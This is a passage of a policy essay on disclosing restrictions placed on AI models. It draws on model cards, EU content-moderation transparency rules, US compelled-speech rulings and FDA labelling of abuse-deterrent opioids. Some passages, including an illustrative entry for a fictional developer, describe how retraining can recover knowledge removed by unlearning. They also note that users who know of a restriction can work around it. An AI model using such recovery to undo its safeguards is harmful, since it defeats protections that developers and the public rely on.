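Trade secrecy is a better reason for leaving out details than for leaving out the whole entry. A rival might learn something from a developer's forget set or training settings, and detailed lists of hazardous knowledge are dangerous for other reasons. But a rival would learn much less from the fact that the developer weakened the model's knowledge of virology. Customers may discover that anyway, at some expense, when the model fails at their tasks. A restriction that reveals a commercial plan is a harder case, such as when a company holds back a skill to sell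 it separately. Both states' redaction rules could handle this, with a line noting that the developer has withheld an item as a trade secret.

The complaint that nobody reads these documents is fair. The Fable 5 card, which disclosed the limit on AI development on page 13, was more than a hundred times the length Mitchell and colleagues intended. Another chapter would make the problem worse. A short section in the same place in every card would help, particularly if the launch post linked to it. Journalists and business customers could then check it on the day of release and warn people who wouldn't open the card themselves.

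### A restrictions entry for an existing card

Tern Labs, the fictional company from the section on hazardous knowledge, could add the following table to its model card, directly after the section on intended use.

| Restriction | Means, and where it applies | Decided by | Notice to users | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced laboratory methods for altering dangerous viruses; introductory virology is also weaker | Unlearning, March 2026, in all products; some knowledge may remain in the weights | Tern | None with the answer | Named auditor; verdict linked |
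| Help with breaking into computers | Classifier that passes requests to an older model, in all products | Tern | Every time | Scores with and without the classifier |
| Recommending candidates in elections | System prompt, in Tern's own app only | Tern | The model explains when asked | Current and past prompts published |
| One restriction on weapons-related requests, with details withheld for public safety | Withheld | Tern, at a government's request | A general refusal message | Named auditor; verdict linked |

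Tern would write below it, "This list covers every subject we deliberately restricted in this version, including by filtering the pretraining data. We last changed the list on 3 March 2026."

The first of those sentences, which says the list is complete, provides much of the benefit. Anthropic's launch post for Fable 5 never claimed that its list of three areas was complete. If a company makes that claim and leaves something out, it has made a false statement, which a customer or an attorney general can act on far more easily than on silence. Having to make the claim would also encourage the company's own staff to check the list before they sign off on the card.

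Tern couldn't list every refusal, because safety training shapes thousands of small behaviours and nobody has counted them all. The entry therefore lists subjects, and a developer would need a rule for which ones to include. One workable rule is to list a subject if the developer set out to restrict it, or if the developer's own tests show that restricting something else noticeably lowered the model's scores on it. The virology in the first row would be listed for the second reason. The entry would still omit any loss that Tern never tested for, so the card should also name the subjects Tern tested.

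## Content-moderation transparency reports

Tern would fill in its table once for each version of its model, whereas social networks take down or hide millions of posts a day. Since 2018, activists and then European lawmakers have worked out in some detail what a platform owes the people whose posts it restricts. Their rules are a useful precedent for AI, although some are hard to copy because changing a model differs from taking down a post.

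### From the Santa Clara Principles to the Digital Services Act

In May 2018, a coalition of organisations, advocates and academics published the Santa Clara Principles, a set of minimum standards for platforms that remove posts or suspend accounts. The Benton Institute's *The Santa Clara Principles on Transparency and Accountability in Content Moderation* explains that a company should publish how many posts it removed and how many accounts it suspended for breaking its rules. It should also tell all users what it prohibits, tell each affected user why it acted, and let that user appeal the decision.

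Companies could ignore the principles, but the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) turned similar ideas into legal duties. Under Article 17, a platform that removes, hides or demotes a user's post, or suspends the account, must send that user a *statement of reasons*. The platform must describe the restriction and its duration, the facts behind it, and the law or rule that the post broke. It must also disclose whether it acted on a complaint and whether it used automated tools, and explain how the user can appeal.

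The platform must also send each statement, without personal details, to a public database. It publishes periodic reports of its totals, including the number of government orders it received. Since the second half of 2025, these reports have followed a common template with fifteen mandatory categories, such as scams and the protection of minors, according to Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules*.

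Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also pay for an independent audit every year and give researchers access to data. Researchers sometimes have to sue for this access. Reuters' *German court orders X to grant data access for Hungary election research* (2026) reports that a Berlin appeals court ordered X to share data on the reach and engagement of posts about Hungary's April election.

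Some users win their appeals. Platforms reversed nearly 50 million moderation decisions in the DSA's first two years, according to Agence Europe's *In Europe, DSA has been used past 2 years*. Users can also go to independent dispute bodies, which overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the disputes they resolved, according to eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*. People presumably pursue cases they expect to win, so this doesn't mean that half of all takedowns are mistakes.

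### Billions of records, and totals that don't match

In early September 2026, the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* held 3.8 billion statements from the previous 180 days, about 21 million a day. The 367 platforms that submitted them had made 43% of the decisions entirely by automated means. The most common reason given was "other violation of provider's terms and conditions", which provides very little information. Much of the total has little to do with speech. Kieran Maynard, who republishes the figures by platform, notes that Google Shopping alone delists hundreds of millions of products a month.

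The best evidence on the quality of these records comes from Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*. They compared all 630 million statements that eight large social networks filed for the second half of 2025 with the networks' first reports in the common format. The two sets of figures describe the same decisions, so they should roughly agree. The table covers actions that seven of the networks took on their own initiative against posts that broke their terms.

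| Platform | Statements in the public database | Actions in the platform's own report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 million | 171.81 million |
| Pinterest | 168.57 million | 184.34 million |
| TikTok | 169.18 million | 258.69 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.01 million |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.79 million |
| YouTube, without advertisements | 0.17 million | 29.95 million |
| X | None | 20.87 million |

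The numbers of actions that Facebook and Pinterest reported come fairly close to the numbers of statements they filed. YouTube reported more than 170 times as many actions as it had filed statements for. Some of the gaps could arise because a company sorted the same action differently in its report and its statements. Snapchat, for example, filed 1.76 million statements about posts reported as illegal, but its own report lists only 2,961 such actions. However, Snapchat filed only 2.45 million statements in total, so different sorting can't account for the other 17 million actions in its report.

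X did worst in the database. It filed statements only about illegal content, labelled almost all of them as concerning synthetic media, and recorded nearly every decision as made without automation and on the day the user posted. Trujillo and colleagues consider this implausible. The law requires platforms to file "without undue delay", but half of X's statements arrived more than a month after the decision. Yet X's periodic report was among the most complete of the eight. On the researchers' five-point scale, X scored 1 for its database entries and 4.67 for its report. The researchers suspect that separate teams produced the two.

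Vague labels are a persistent problem. Pinterest gave the content type of every post as "other", and earlier studies that Trujillo and colleagues review found that platforms often cited their terms of service without identifying the rule. Precise numbers can also be hard to interpret. YouTube reported that its automated moderation of users' posts was 98.9% accurate but had a *recall* of 0.15%, which would normally mean that it missed nearly every post it should have caught. Both figures can be correct if violations are rare, because leaving a harmless post alone counts as an accurate decision. YouTube may also have calculated recall differently from the other platforms, most of which reported figures above 70%.

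These comparisons test only whether a platform's records agree with one another. The database doesn't identify the posts, so a researcher can't look one up and judge whether it broke the rules. If a company left the same takedowns out of both sets of records, its totals would still match.

Still, the common format made the contradictions much easier to find, because the European Commission had deliberately matched the template's categories to the database's. AI developers have no equivalent, so a reader comparing two companies' restrictions has to work from cards with different headings. When Snap, which runs Snapchat, replaced its first report in the new format after a month, it kept the original available, as its *European Union DSA Transparency Report (Version 2.0)* (2026) shows. Anthropic did not do the same with the Fable 5 system card.

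### Danny Mekić's hidden account

A statement of reasons is useful only if the platform sends it. On 11 October 2023, Danny Mekić, a legal academic in Amsterdam, posted on X about an EU proposal to scan private chats for child sexual abuse material, quoting a critic of the plan and linking to a news article. X's automated system looked for particular words, and the post contained the Dutch word for child pornography. X stopped suggesting his account in searches, left his posts out of search results, and hid them from people who didn't follow him. This is often called *shadow banning*, because the user can keep posting and sees no sign of the restriction.

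Mekić found out two days later, when other users told him they couldn't find him. He wrote to X and got an automated acknowledgement. On 16 October, X decided that the restriction was a mistake and lifted it, again without telling him. In November, it answered his request for his data by referring him to its privacy policy. It did not identify the post that had led to the restriction until January 2024, in a letter from its lawyer, after he had sued.

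He brought two cases and represented himself in both. In the first, a small claim, X argued that he had kept the main functions of his paid account and that its terms allowed it to withdraw features at any time, with or without notice. The Court of Amsterdam (2024) held that those terms were unfair and that X had broken its contract. It awarded him the $1.87 of his subscription fee that he had asked for. It also ordered X to give him a working point of contact within two weeks or pay €100 a day.

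The court found that X had also breached Article 17. X had objected that sending such explanations was impractical on a platform of its size, but the judge answered that the law holds large platforms to a higher standard of transparency. He neither ordered X to send a statement of reasons nor formally declared the breach, because by then Mekić knew what had happened.

Mekić's other case concerned his personal data and had larger consequences. The Rechtbank Amsterdam (2024), the same court under its Dutch name, held that X should have told him about the restriction at the time so that he could object. It gave X a month to explain the automated decision, including the factors behind it, and to show him its reputation scores for his account and an internal log called Guano, which lists every action taken on an account. X would owe €4,000 for each day it was late. The judge noted that Mekić had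 not asked for the algorithm and had no right to it.

X appealed and released the log with large parts blacked out, citing trade secrets. The appeal judges reviewed the full version section by section, as ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026) describes. They rejected most of X's claims because the company had given only general warnings that people might get around its systems. X could withhold the names of employees, which Mekić didn't want, and could give only the day of automated actions instead of the exact time, because knowing how fast its systems act might help someone running bots.

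That ruling came on 14 April 2026, two and a half years after a five-day restriction, and few users would have persisted for so long. Until then, Mekić had received about 10% of his data, according to MLex's *X must grant user access to his own data* (2026). Claudia van Bruggen, the state secretary for justice, told the Dutch parliament in *Antwoorden Kamervragen over de rechtelijke uitspraak* (2026) that the ruling applied existing law and that enforcing it was up to the parties.

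Mekić could at least prove that something had happened, since anyone could search for his name. Leerssen (2024) points out in *The DSA’s first shadow banning case* that users would have more trouble proving that a platform had ranked their posts lower in its recommendations. The hidden limit on Fable 5 in June was more like a lower ranking, because users can't tell from a somewhat worse answer that anyone has interfered.

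Anthropic justified its silence by arguing that people who know about a restriction can work around it. Leerssen also discusses this argument and accepts that explanations could in theory help spammers and criminals. But the DSA has no general exception for this risk, only narrow ones for deceptive commercial content and law enforcement. Under a similar rule for AI, Anthropic would have had to notify users from the first day or delay the release until it could.

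### Takedowns compared with changes to a model

A platform decides separately on each post it takes down. The person who posted it has a strong reason to contest the decision, and the platform can restore the post without changing anything else. A developer that trains a model to avoid a subject makes one decision that affects every later answer on that subject. It has no list of the people affected, many of whom haven't asked their questions yet, and it can reverse the change for one person who complains only by giving her a different model.

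The person using the model is also less like Mekić than like the people who searched for his account and found nothing. The DSA entitled him to an explanation but did not entitle them to one, although they had lost access to what he wrote. An AI rule that copied Article 17 word for word would therefore protect authors, even though most of the people affected are readers.

Classifiers are much closer to takedowns because each time one intervenes, the system makes a separate decision about a known user's request. Fable 5's fallback message already notifies the user. The developer could add a short reason and a button for reporting mistakes, and count interventions by subject. The table shows how the DSA's main duties might apply to both kinds of restriction.

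| Duty under the DSA | A classifier intervenes | Training has changed the model |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the restriction to the affected user | A message with the answer, naming the subject | A notice when the developer releases the version, and a general notice on the subject |
| Let the user appeal | A reviewer can correct the classifier or approve the user for access | Users can report errors, but a correction has to wait for a new version |
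| File each decision in a public database | Totals by subject, because the requests themselves may be private | One entry for each change |
| Report government orders | The number, with the subjects | The government, the subject and what the developer did |
| Pay for an independent audit | The auditor samples requests that the classifier flagged and missed | The auditor compares the model before and after |

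Notifying users is the most valuable of these duties, and developers can do it more widely than it first seems. A change in the weights doesn't trigger a message, but a developer can use a separate classifier to recognise the affected subject. If a company has weakened its model's knowledge of virology, for example, its app could respond to questions about viruses with a warning that the model is less reliable on this subject and a link to the model card. The warning would sometimes appear beside a good answer, but a student can ignore it, and that does less harm than relying on a bad answer. The warning would be harder to deliver through another company's product, such as the pool shop's chatbot, unless the developer sent it in a form that the shop's software could display.

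Individual appeals don't work for changes made in training. If thousands of people report that a model wrongly refuses questions about a disputed border, the developer has useful evidence for its next version, but it can't decide each complaint separately. A process closer to public comment would suit such changes better. The developer would publish the complaints it received and what it did about them.

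Platforms' figures on government orders are a good precedent, and the Oversight Board has already asked AI companies to publish government requests. A bare count would be less informative for a model, though. The number of posts a government orders a platform to remove gives some idea of the scale, but a single order to a developer could change how a model answers millions of questions. Readers would therefore need to know which government made the order and what it covered.

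Of the practices used in content moderation, outside audits would work best for AI, because an auditor can examine a training change that users couldn't detect. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) covers 21 platforms and two search engines, so very large companies can evidently give auditors access without publishing their secrets. However, a yearly audit would be too slow for AI, since Anthropic released Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 within five months. An auditor would have to examine each major version, or at least be able to obtain older ones afterwards.

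The mismatched totals are also a reason to be wary of self-reporting. Trujillo and colleagues could catch errors only because platforms had to report the same decisions twice. If an AI developer publishes only a list of restrictions, outsiders have nothing to compare it with. If the developer also had to publish test scores for each subject before and after applying the restrictions, a large drop that the list didn't explain would suggest that the list was incomplete.

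### Compelled speech in the United States

Several American states have also required reports on content moderation, and X has challenged two of their laws under the First Amendment. The amendment limits the government's power to make people and companies speak, as well as its power to silence them.

California's law, passed in 2022, required large social networks to report to the state's attorney general twice a year. They had to state whether their terms defined hate speech or racism, extremism, disinformation, harassment and foreign political interference, and give any definitions. They also had to describe their policies on each subject and report how many posts they had flagged and acted on. A company that omitted or misrepresented something important could be penalized up to $15,000 per violation per day.

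The case depended on which legal test applied. The lenient test comes from *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court decision about a lawyer's advertising, and covers "purely factual and uncontroversial" disclosures in commercial speech. For most other compelled speech, the state has to pass *strict scrutiny*, which few laws survive. It must show that it has a compelling interest and that no less restrictive rule would serve that interest.

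The trial judge applied *Zauderer* and sided with California. In September 2024, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed that decision in *X Corp. v. Bonta*. California had argued that the law was only a transparency measure, to which Judge Milan Smith (2024) replied, "transparency into what?" He wrote that the reports were not commercial speech, because a company would have to describe its policies in the state's categories and so reveal its opinion on contested questions, such as whether posts about election fraud count as misinformation.

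Smith concluded that the reporting rules probably failed strict scrutiny, and the court ordered a preliminary injunction against them. He suggested that a company might instead disclose whether it moderated certain categories without defining them, or share a sample of removed posts without giving reasons, but he did not decide whether those rules would be lawful. He also left open whether California could require companies to submit their terms of service and describe how they enforce them. X eventually won the case, according to Engadget's *X sues New York over hate speech disclosure law*.

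In *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California's Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)*, the law professor Eric Goldman (2024) observed that the Ninth Circuit's ruling departed from the Supreme Court's recent direction. In his reading, the justices increasingly treat all compelled corporate speech as commercial, which makes the weaker *Zauderer* test easier to apply.

Judge John Cronan reached the opposite result in New York in August 2026. The state's Stop Hiding Hate Act requires similar reports, and X again argued that they would force it to disclose sensitive and controversial speech. Cronan dismissed the case and barred X from bringing the same claims again (Stempel, 2026). He compared the reports to calorie labels. Burger King chooses to sell more fattening food than the salad chain Sweetgreen, he wrote, but "the disclosure of calorie information remains purely factual."

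New York's highest court had already taken a similar view of another state law, which requires social networks to have a policy on "hateful conduct". Bloomberg Law's *New York Online Hate Speech Law Clears First Amendment Hurdle* (2026) reports that the court found the law probably constitutional because companies don't have to adopt the state's definition. A federal appeals court had asked the state court to interpret the law and still has to decide the case.

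The Ninth Circuit's ruling carries more weight than Cronan's because he is a trial judge. It also binds the federal courts in California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters. A company challenging a state's AI documentation law would therefore have good reason to sue there.

Calorie labels are a better comparison for disclosures of most AI restrictions than for disclosures of hate speech policies. An entry like Tern's can cover only what the developer did to a product it sells, which affects what customers get for their money. Smith acknowledged that his court had treated warnings on retail products as commercial speech because they communicate the terms of a transaction. A notice that an older model will answer some requests seems to fit that description well.

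For political edits, much would depend on the law's wording. A law requiring developers to explain how they define misinformation and whether they train their models to avoid it would closely resemble the California rules that X defeated, and a court might strike it down even if customers found the disclosures useful. Smith gave the example of a law requiring a social network to disclose its managers' political affiliations. Some customers might choose a platform on that basis, he wrote, but the disclosure still wouldn't be commercial speech.

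A legislature could reduce the risk by asking developers to list, in their own words, the subjects on which they had deliberately changed the model, instead of giving them categories such as extremism or hate speech. It could also ask for the model's answers to a fixed set of questions before and after the change, much like Smith's sample of removed posts. Perplexity would then have had to show what R1 wrote about Taiwan before and after retraining, but not to defend either answer as neutral.

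## Drug labels

X's lawsuits were about whether a state can make a company publish facts about its product at all. The US government goes much further with prescription drugs, because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves the company's wording before the drug goes on sale. Drug labels are especially relevant to AI because some drug companies have changed a product to remove a dangerous use, by making opioid tablets harder to crush and inject, and then wanted credit for the change. The FDA had to decide what they could claim, and later studies tested whether the new tablets reduced harm.

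### How companies write and change a label

A drug's *label* includes the full prescribing information for doctors, often dozens of pages, as well as the sticker on the bottle. A federal regulation, 21 CFR 201.57, requires the prescribing information to begin with a page of highlights, followed by 17 numbered sections, including approved uses (section 1), warnings (section 5), and abuse and dependence (section 9). A doctor comparing two opioids can therefore turn to section 9 of each. The FDA introduced this layout in its *Requirements on Content and Format of Labeling* (2006).

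A drug company writes the first draft of its drug's label. According to RAPS's *Pharmaceutical Labeling in the US*, an industry handbook, the company must submit the prescribing information, any required patient leaflet and the packaging when it applies for approval. FDA reviewers ask for changes and negotiate the text with the company. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Labeling Requirements for Prescription Drugs and/or Insulin* prohibits even implied claims without adequate evidence, and requires companies to update a label when new information makes it inaccurate or misleading. Labels carry the date of their latest revision, and the government posts them online.

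A company normally needs FDA approval before it changes a drug's label. But if it learns of a new danger, it can add or strengthen a warning as soon as it notifies the FDA, which reviews the change afterwards. It can't use this process to make the drug sound safer.

Until 2007, the FDA had to negotiate changes to an existing label or threaten to take the drug off the market. A law passed that year lets the agency order safety changes. On 31 July 2025 the FDA required new text for all opioid painkillers, as *FDA Requires Major Changes to Opioid Pain Medication Labeling to Emphasize Risks* (2025) reports. It told companies to delete the phrase "extended treatment period", which could suggest that evidence supported taking opioids indefinitely. Companies also had to add numerical estimates of the risks of addiction and overdose.

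A drug company remains responsible for its label after the FDA approves it. Diana Levine, a Vermont musician, lost her arm after a clinic injected her with the nausea drug Phenergan by a risky method. She sued the maker, Wyeth, for not warning strongly enough, and a jury awarded her millions of dollars. Wyeth argued that it couldn't have changed a label the FDA had approved. The U.S. Supreme Court sided with Levine in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009). The Court found that Wyeth could have strengthened the warning itself, that nothing showed the FDA would have rejected the change, and that a manufacturer is responsible for its label "at all times".

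If AI developers had a similar duty, Perplexity would have had to correct R1 1776's model card promptly, as well as fix the model, once researchers found refusals in the compressed version.

### OxyContin's new tablet

The FDA approved Purdue Pharma's OxyContin in 1995. The tablet releases the opioid oxycodone slowly, so a patient in constant pain needs fewer doses. People who abused it often crushed the tablet to get the whole dose at once, which made a fatal overdose more likely.

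Purdue designed a harder OxyContin tablet that turns into a gel when wet. The FDA rejected its first application, partly because the supporting studies were poor. Purdue had also planned to sell the two strongest doses in the old form and the weaker ones in the new form, all under the same name. FDA officials feared that doctors would assume all the tablets were harder to abuse. *Reformulated Oxycontin Creating Public Health Problems* (Wolfe, 2020) quotes their objection. Perplexity's customers had a similar problem with the compressed version of R1 1776.

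The FDA approved the new tablet on 5 April 2010. The agency didn't require new clinical trials because the body absorbed the old and new versions about equally well. Purdue could sell the new tablet right away, but the label included no specific information about deterring abuse, according to a 2015 FDA memorandum. The FDA ordered Purdue to study whether abuse fell, and Purdue had to wait for permission to claim a benefit on the label.

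It got permission on 16 April 2013. The most important evidence was an experiment with 30 recreational opioid users who had snorted drugs before. Each received the new tablet, the old tablet, pure oxycodone and a placebo at different times, without being told which was which. They rated how much they liked each one, and whether they would take it again, on scales from 0 to 100 where 50 was neutral. The table shows the average of their highest ratings.

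| Rating | New tablet, finely crushed | Old tablet, finely crushed | Pure oxycodone powder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liking | 80.4 | 94.0 | 89.3 |
| Willingness to take it again | 64.0 | 89.6 | 86.6 |

The users liked the new tablet less, but most still liked it a good deal. About 43% showed no reduction in liking compared with the old tablet, while 29% showed a reduction of at least half. Purdue had to include these figures in the label. A statement that average liking fell by nearly 14 points would have been accurate, but doctors would not have learned from it that many users liked the new tablet no less than the old one.

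In the approved summary, Purdue could write that the tablet's properties were "expected to" make injection difficult and reduce snorting, but it had to add that people could still abuse the drug by injecting, snorting or swallowing it. Follow-up studies were under way by then, but the FDA concluded in its *Determination That the OXYCONTIN (Oxycodone Hydrochloride) Drug Products* (2013) that they "suggest, but do not confirm" a fall in abuse by routes other than swallowing.

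The decision was worth a lot of money to Purdue. On the same day, the FDA (2013) ruled that the old tablet's benefits no longer outweighed its risks and said it would approve no generic copies. Purdue also got three years of exclusive rights to the new label information on snorting. A company with so much to gain from a safety claim shouldn't be the only judge of it. AI developers can have similar motives, as the dispute over Anthropic's limits on AI research showed.

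### The evidence behind a deterrence claim

The FDA's *Abuse-Deterrent Opioids* (2015) explains what evidence the agency wants from companies making such claims and describes four kinds of study. The last column of the table lists a possible rough equivalent of each for an AI model with a weakened skill.

| Study | What it measures for a tablet | Rough equivalent for an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory tests | The effort needed to defeat the tablet's design | The effort needed to bring the skill back |
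| Absorption tests | How much of the drug reaches the blood, and how fast, before and after tampering | How well the model does the task, before and after such efforts |
| Tests with experienced users | Whether they like the altered drug less | Whether volunteers get less far with a harmless version of a dangerous task |
| Studies after launch | Whether abuse, addiction, overdoses and deaths fall | Whether misuse falls |

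The first three normally come before launch and can support the word "expected". To say that its drug *has* reduced abuse, a company also needs evidence from the community. The FDA generally requires a comparison with another product. If a deterrent version of the same opioid is already available, the company should normally test its new tablet against that version, so that a weak deterrent doesn't look good just because it was compared with an ordinary tablet.

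Under the guidance, a claim should also name the routes of abuse that the tablet deters and make clear that abuse remains possible. The label can describe the laboratory tests in general terms to avoid giving readers "a road map" for defeating the tablet, but it needs to give the results from human volunteers in enough detail to support the claim. AI developers could similarly report test scores in detail and describe forget sets only in general terms.

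The FDA also expects people to find ways around a deterrent over time. If the deterrent no longer has a meaningful effect as a result, the agency may require a new label.

### Opana ER: a refused claim and a worse form of abuse

The drug company Endo also made its opioid tablet Opana ER harder to crush. In August 2012, Endo asked the FDA to rule that the company had withdrawn the old version for safety reasons, and to block generic copies (Gaffney, 2013, *In Shift, FDA Denies Endo Petition to Ban Generic Painkiller*). It also applied for permission to describe the new tablet as abuse-deterrent.

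The FDA refused both requests in May 2013, less than a month after approving Purdue's claim. BioCentury's *FDA denies Endo petition* reports that the agency disputed the new tablet's "alleged safety advantages" and noted that people could still defeat its slow release. Two generic versions of the old tablet stayed on the market.

In June 2017, the FDA asked Endo to stop selling the new tablet. After Endo changed the tablet, many users had switched from snorting the drug to injecting it, which the agency linked to outbreaks of HIV and hepatitis C and to a serious blood disorder. Endo agreed the following month, as Consultant360's *FDA Alerts* reported at the time.

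The 2013 refusal kept a doubtful claim off the tablet's label but did not stop its sale. The 2015 guidance warned of the same danger, that deterring only snorting could lead people to inject. An AI restriction could have a similar effect. If a developer makes its hosted model refuse most security questions, some users may switch to an open-weight model, where anyone can remove the refusals and no company can monitor use. Testing only the restricted model would not detect this.

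### What happened after OxyContin changed

The FDA's advisers reviewed Purdue's four required studies in September 2020, more than ten years after the agency approved the new tablet. The table combines results reported by The Hospitalist (2020) with the FDA's conclusions, as summarised by Wolfe.

| Study | Result | FDA's reading |
|---|---|---|
| 66,897 assessments of people in or considered for addiction treatment | Injecting and snorting of OxyContin fell by up to 52%, relative to other opioids | Abuse by these routes fell, but the evidence on overall abuse was not compelling |
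| 308,465 calls to poison centres | Calls about intentional OxyContin exposures fell by up to 28% | Wider trends might explain the fall |
| 63,528 people entering treatment | OxyContin abuse fell by up to 27%, relative to other opioids | Mixed, and not compelling |
| Insurance claims for 297,836 OxyContin patients and 659,673 others | No evidence of an effect on overdoses | No demonstrated reduction in overdose risk |

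The advisers voted 20 to 7, with one abstention, that the new tablet had meaningfully reduced abuse by routes other than swallowing. Only two thought it had reduced overall abuse, and only one thought it had reduced overdoses. The votes mostly supported the cautious 2013 wording. If Purdue had been allowed to write that the tablet prevented overdoses, the label would have carried an unsupported claim for years.

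Some users appear to have switched drugs. *2013 Update in addiction medicine for the generalist* describes research by Cicero and colleagues on patients entering treatment between July 2009 and March 2012. After the new tablet arrived, a smaller share of patients used long-acting oxycodone and a larger share used heroin. *Comparing the effects of decreasing prescription opioid shipments*, a study of West Virginia, also describes a possible shift to heroin and fentanyl, although overdoses from prescribed opioids fell.

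It is hard to tell how much of this shift the new tablet caused, because police were also closing clinics that sold prescriptions freely, treatment centres were opening, and heroin was cheap. The FDA thought it unclear whether the change had produced a net public health benefit, according to Pink Sheet's *OxyContin Reformulation Reduced Abuse Via Non-Oral Routes But Not Overall Abuse*. Wolfe, who spoke for the consumer group Public Citizen, thought recent studies raised serious doubts about that benefit. *Reframing the Overdose Crisis* adds that most opioid-related deaths in Canada did not involve taking tablets by non-oral routes, so even a perfect deterrent could have prevented only a minority of them.

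### Whether doctors and patients read labels

A carefully worded label helps only if people read it and act on it. In 1998 the FDA strengthened the warnings on cisapride, a heartburn drug that could dangerously disturb the heart's rhythm, and the manufacturer wrote to doctors. Yet over the next year, prescribing to patients who should not have taken the drug hardly fell.

Some of the FDA's advisers worried that doctors would think an abuse-deterrent opioid tablet was less addictive. One said that it might give them "a false sense of security". In its 2015 guidance, the agency called for research on a simple graph or chart that would show prescribers how much a product affects each route of abuse, so it evidently thought that several paragraphs of text could be improved on.

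The new claims also didn't lead doctors to prescribe many more of these tablets. By Wolfe's figures, abuse-deterrent products made up 2.2% of opioid prescriptions in 2011 and 1.8% in 2019. Price and insurance coverage may explain much of this, so it is weak evidence about whether doctors read the labels. Patients are even less likely than doctors to study section 9, which companies write for professionals.

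An AI developer should therefore not assume that a precise entry on page 200 of a system card will inform anyone. The page of highlights on a drug label is a good example to follow, as long as the caveat appears beside the claim. If the developer writes only "reduced cyber capabilities" in the highlights, readers may overestimate the protection, as the FDA's advisers feared doctors would.

### A label for a weakened model

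Under the FDA's standards, Anthropic could have announced that it tried to reduce the hacking skills of Opus 4.7, but it would have needed results before implying that the attempt worked. Its claim about Fable 5.2 did include a comparison, with Opus 5.5, but no test or scores.

The fictional Tern Labs could write a much more useful entry by publishing some figures that it had shared only with its auditor:

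> In March 2026, we used unlearning to weaken this model's knowledge of advanced laboratory methods for altering dangerous viruses. Its score on a confidential multiple-choice exam fell from 72% to 30%. Guessing would give 25%. After the same retraining, it scored 61% and the original model scored 70%. Customers who retrain the model may therefore recover much of the knowledge. We have not measured whether this change reduces misuse.

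Without the retraining result, readers could take the first score to mean that the knowledge is almost gone. The date matters because a later attack might recover more. If one did, Tern would have to update the entry, as a drug company must when its label becomes misleading.

A marketing department may find the last sentence the hardest to accept, but OxyContin's history shows why it belongs there. The experiment behind Purdue's claim measured how much recreational users liked a crushed tablet, which could not show how many overdoses the new tablet would prevent. Similarly, a drop in a model's exam scores is evidence about the model, but not about how many people will succeed in making a weapon, because they may use another model or a textbook.

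Developers would also need to report what legitimate users lost because of the change. Some patients had crushed the old OxyContin to mix it with food or take it through a feeding tube. The FDA's guidance says crushable or liquid opioids should remain available for people who can't swallow tablets, such as some patients in hospices. Tern's customers who study vaccines similarly need a model that knows introductory virology, so the card's entry about Tern's weakness in that subject belongs next to the safety claim.

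### Differences between drugs and AI models

A tablet's composition stays the same after it leaves the factory, but a developer can change a model's system prompt or classifier overnight. Developers also replace whole models within months, whereas Purdue's label took three years to gain its deterrence claim and the follow-up evidence took ten. A similar study of an AI model might finish after people had stopped using that version. An AI label would have to specify the version and safeguards it covers, and state which results came from an earlier version.

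Laboratory evidence, however, is much easier to get for AI than for drugs. A developer can give the original and altered models the same thousand questions in an afternoon, without recruiting volunteers or exposing anyone to a drug. The cost of testing is therefore a weaker excuse for an AI company than for a drug company, at least for scores before and after a restriction.

Drugs also have a limited list of approved uses. The FDA approved OxyContin for moderate to severe pain that needs round-the-clock treatment, and companies design trials around such specific uses. But people use the same chatbot for virology homework, legal letters and recipes. No developer can test every subject that a restriction might affect, so a model's label has to list the subjects the developer tested.

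Harm from drugs is also easier to notice, whereas the swimming pool attendant would probably not know there was anything to report. Drug companies must report serious and unexpected side effects to the FDA, normally within 15 days, and doctors and patients can also send reports. The FDA considered such reports when it compared the old and new OxyContin. Reports alone can't establish a cause, as the poison-centre study showed, but they help officials decide what to investigate.

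A developer has one advantage over a drug company because it can see how people use a model on its own servers. With suitable privacy protections, it could sample conversations on a restricted subject and publish how often the model failed to help with a harmless request. It couldn't do this for an open-weight model running on other people's computers.

The largest difference is that AI developers don't need a licence. The FDA could refuse Endo's claim before doctors saw it, whereas no American agency approves model cards. California can sue a large developer over a misleading statement about catastrophic risk, but only after the statement is published. But some rules about claims don't depend on licensing. The Federal Trade Commission already expects advertisers to have a reasonable basis for factual claims, and a legislature could apply a more detailed version of that rule to claims about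 weakened skills.

### Proposals for an FDA for AI

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, also wants licensing. Shibu (2026), in *He Helped Create Modern AI*, reported in October that Hinton had proposed an approval system modelled on the FDA, under which companies would have to convince a regulator that a model is safe before releasing it. According to *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026), from the Chinese news site IT之家, Hinton said that drug companies do a great deal of work, costing around a billion dollars, to satisfy the FDA, and argued that AI should face at least the same requirement. He guessed that things might get much worse within a year or two as AI increasingly improves itself.

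Hinton's proposal would address a danger that labels can't. If a model could help kill thousands of people, describing the risk accurately would not be enough. But the FDA's record with opioids is mixed. It approved the original OxyContin, and in 2010 prescription opioids were involved in 16,651 overdose deaths in the United States. A regulator can judge a product safe for its intended use but fail to anticipate what people will do with it. This would be a particular problem with AI because its uses are so varied.

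The Trump administration has rejected the idea of an FDA-style regulator for AI. Sriram Krishnan, its departing AI adviser, said the administration would not require formal licences, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026). *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in July, predicted that the industry and the administration would instead converge on something like FINRA, the industry-funded body that oversees American stockbrokers.

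Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, objects to a regulator that the White House controls. He prefers independent standards and audits that build on companies' existing safety systems. His concern is especially serious for political edits, because an official who could approve the wording of a model card could also press a developer to describe one party's views as neutral, or delay a model whose answers the president disliked.

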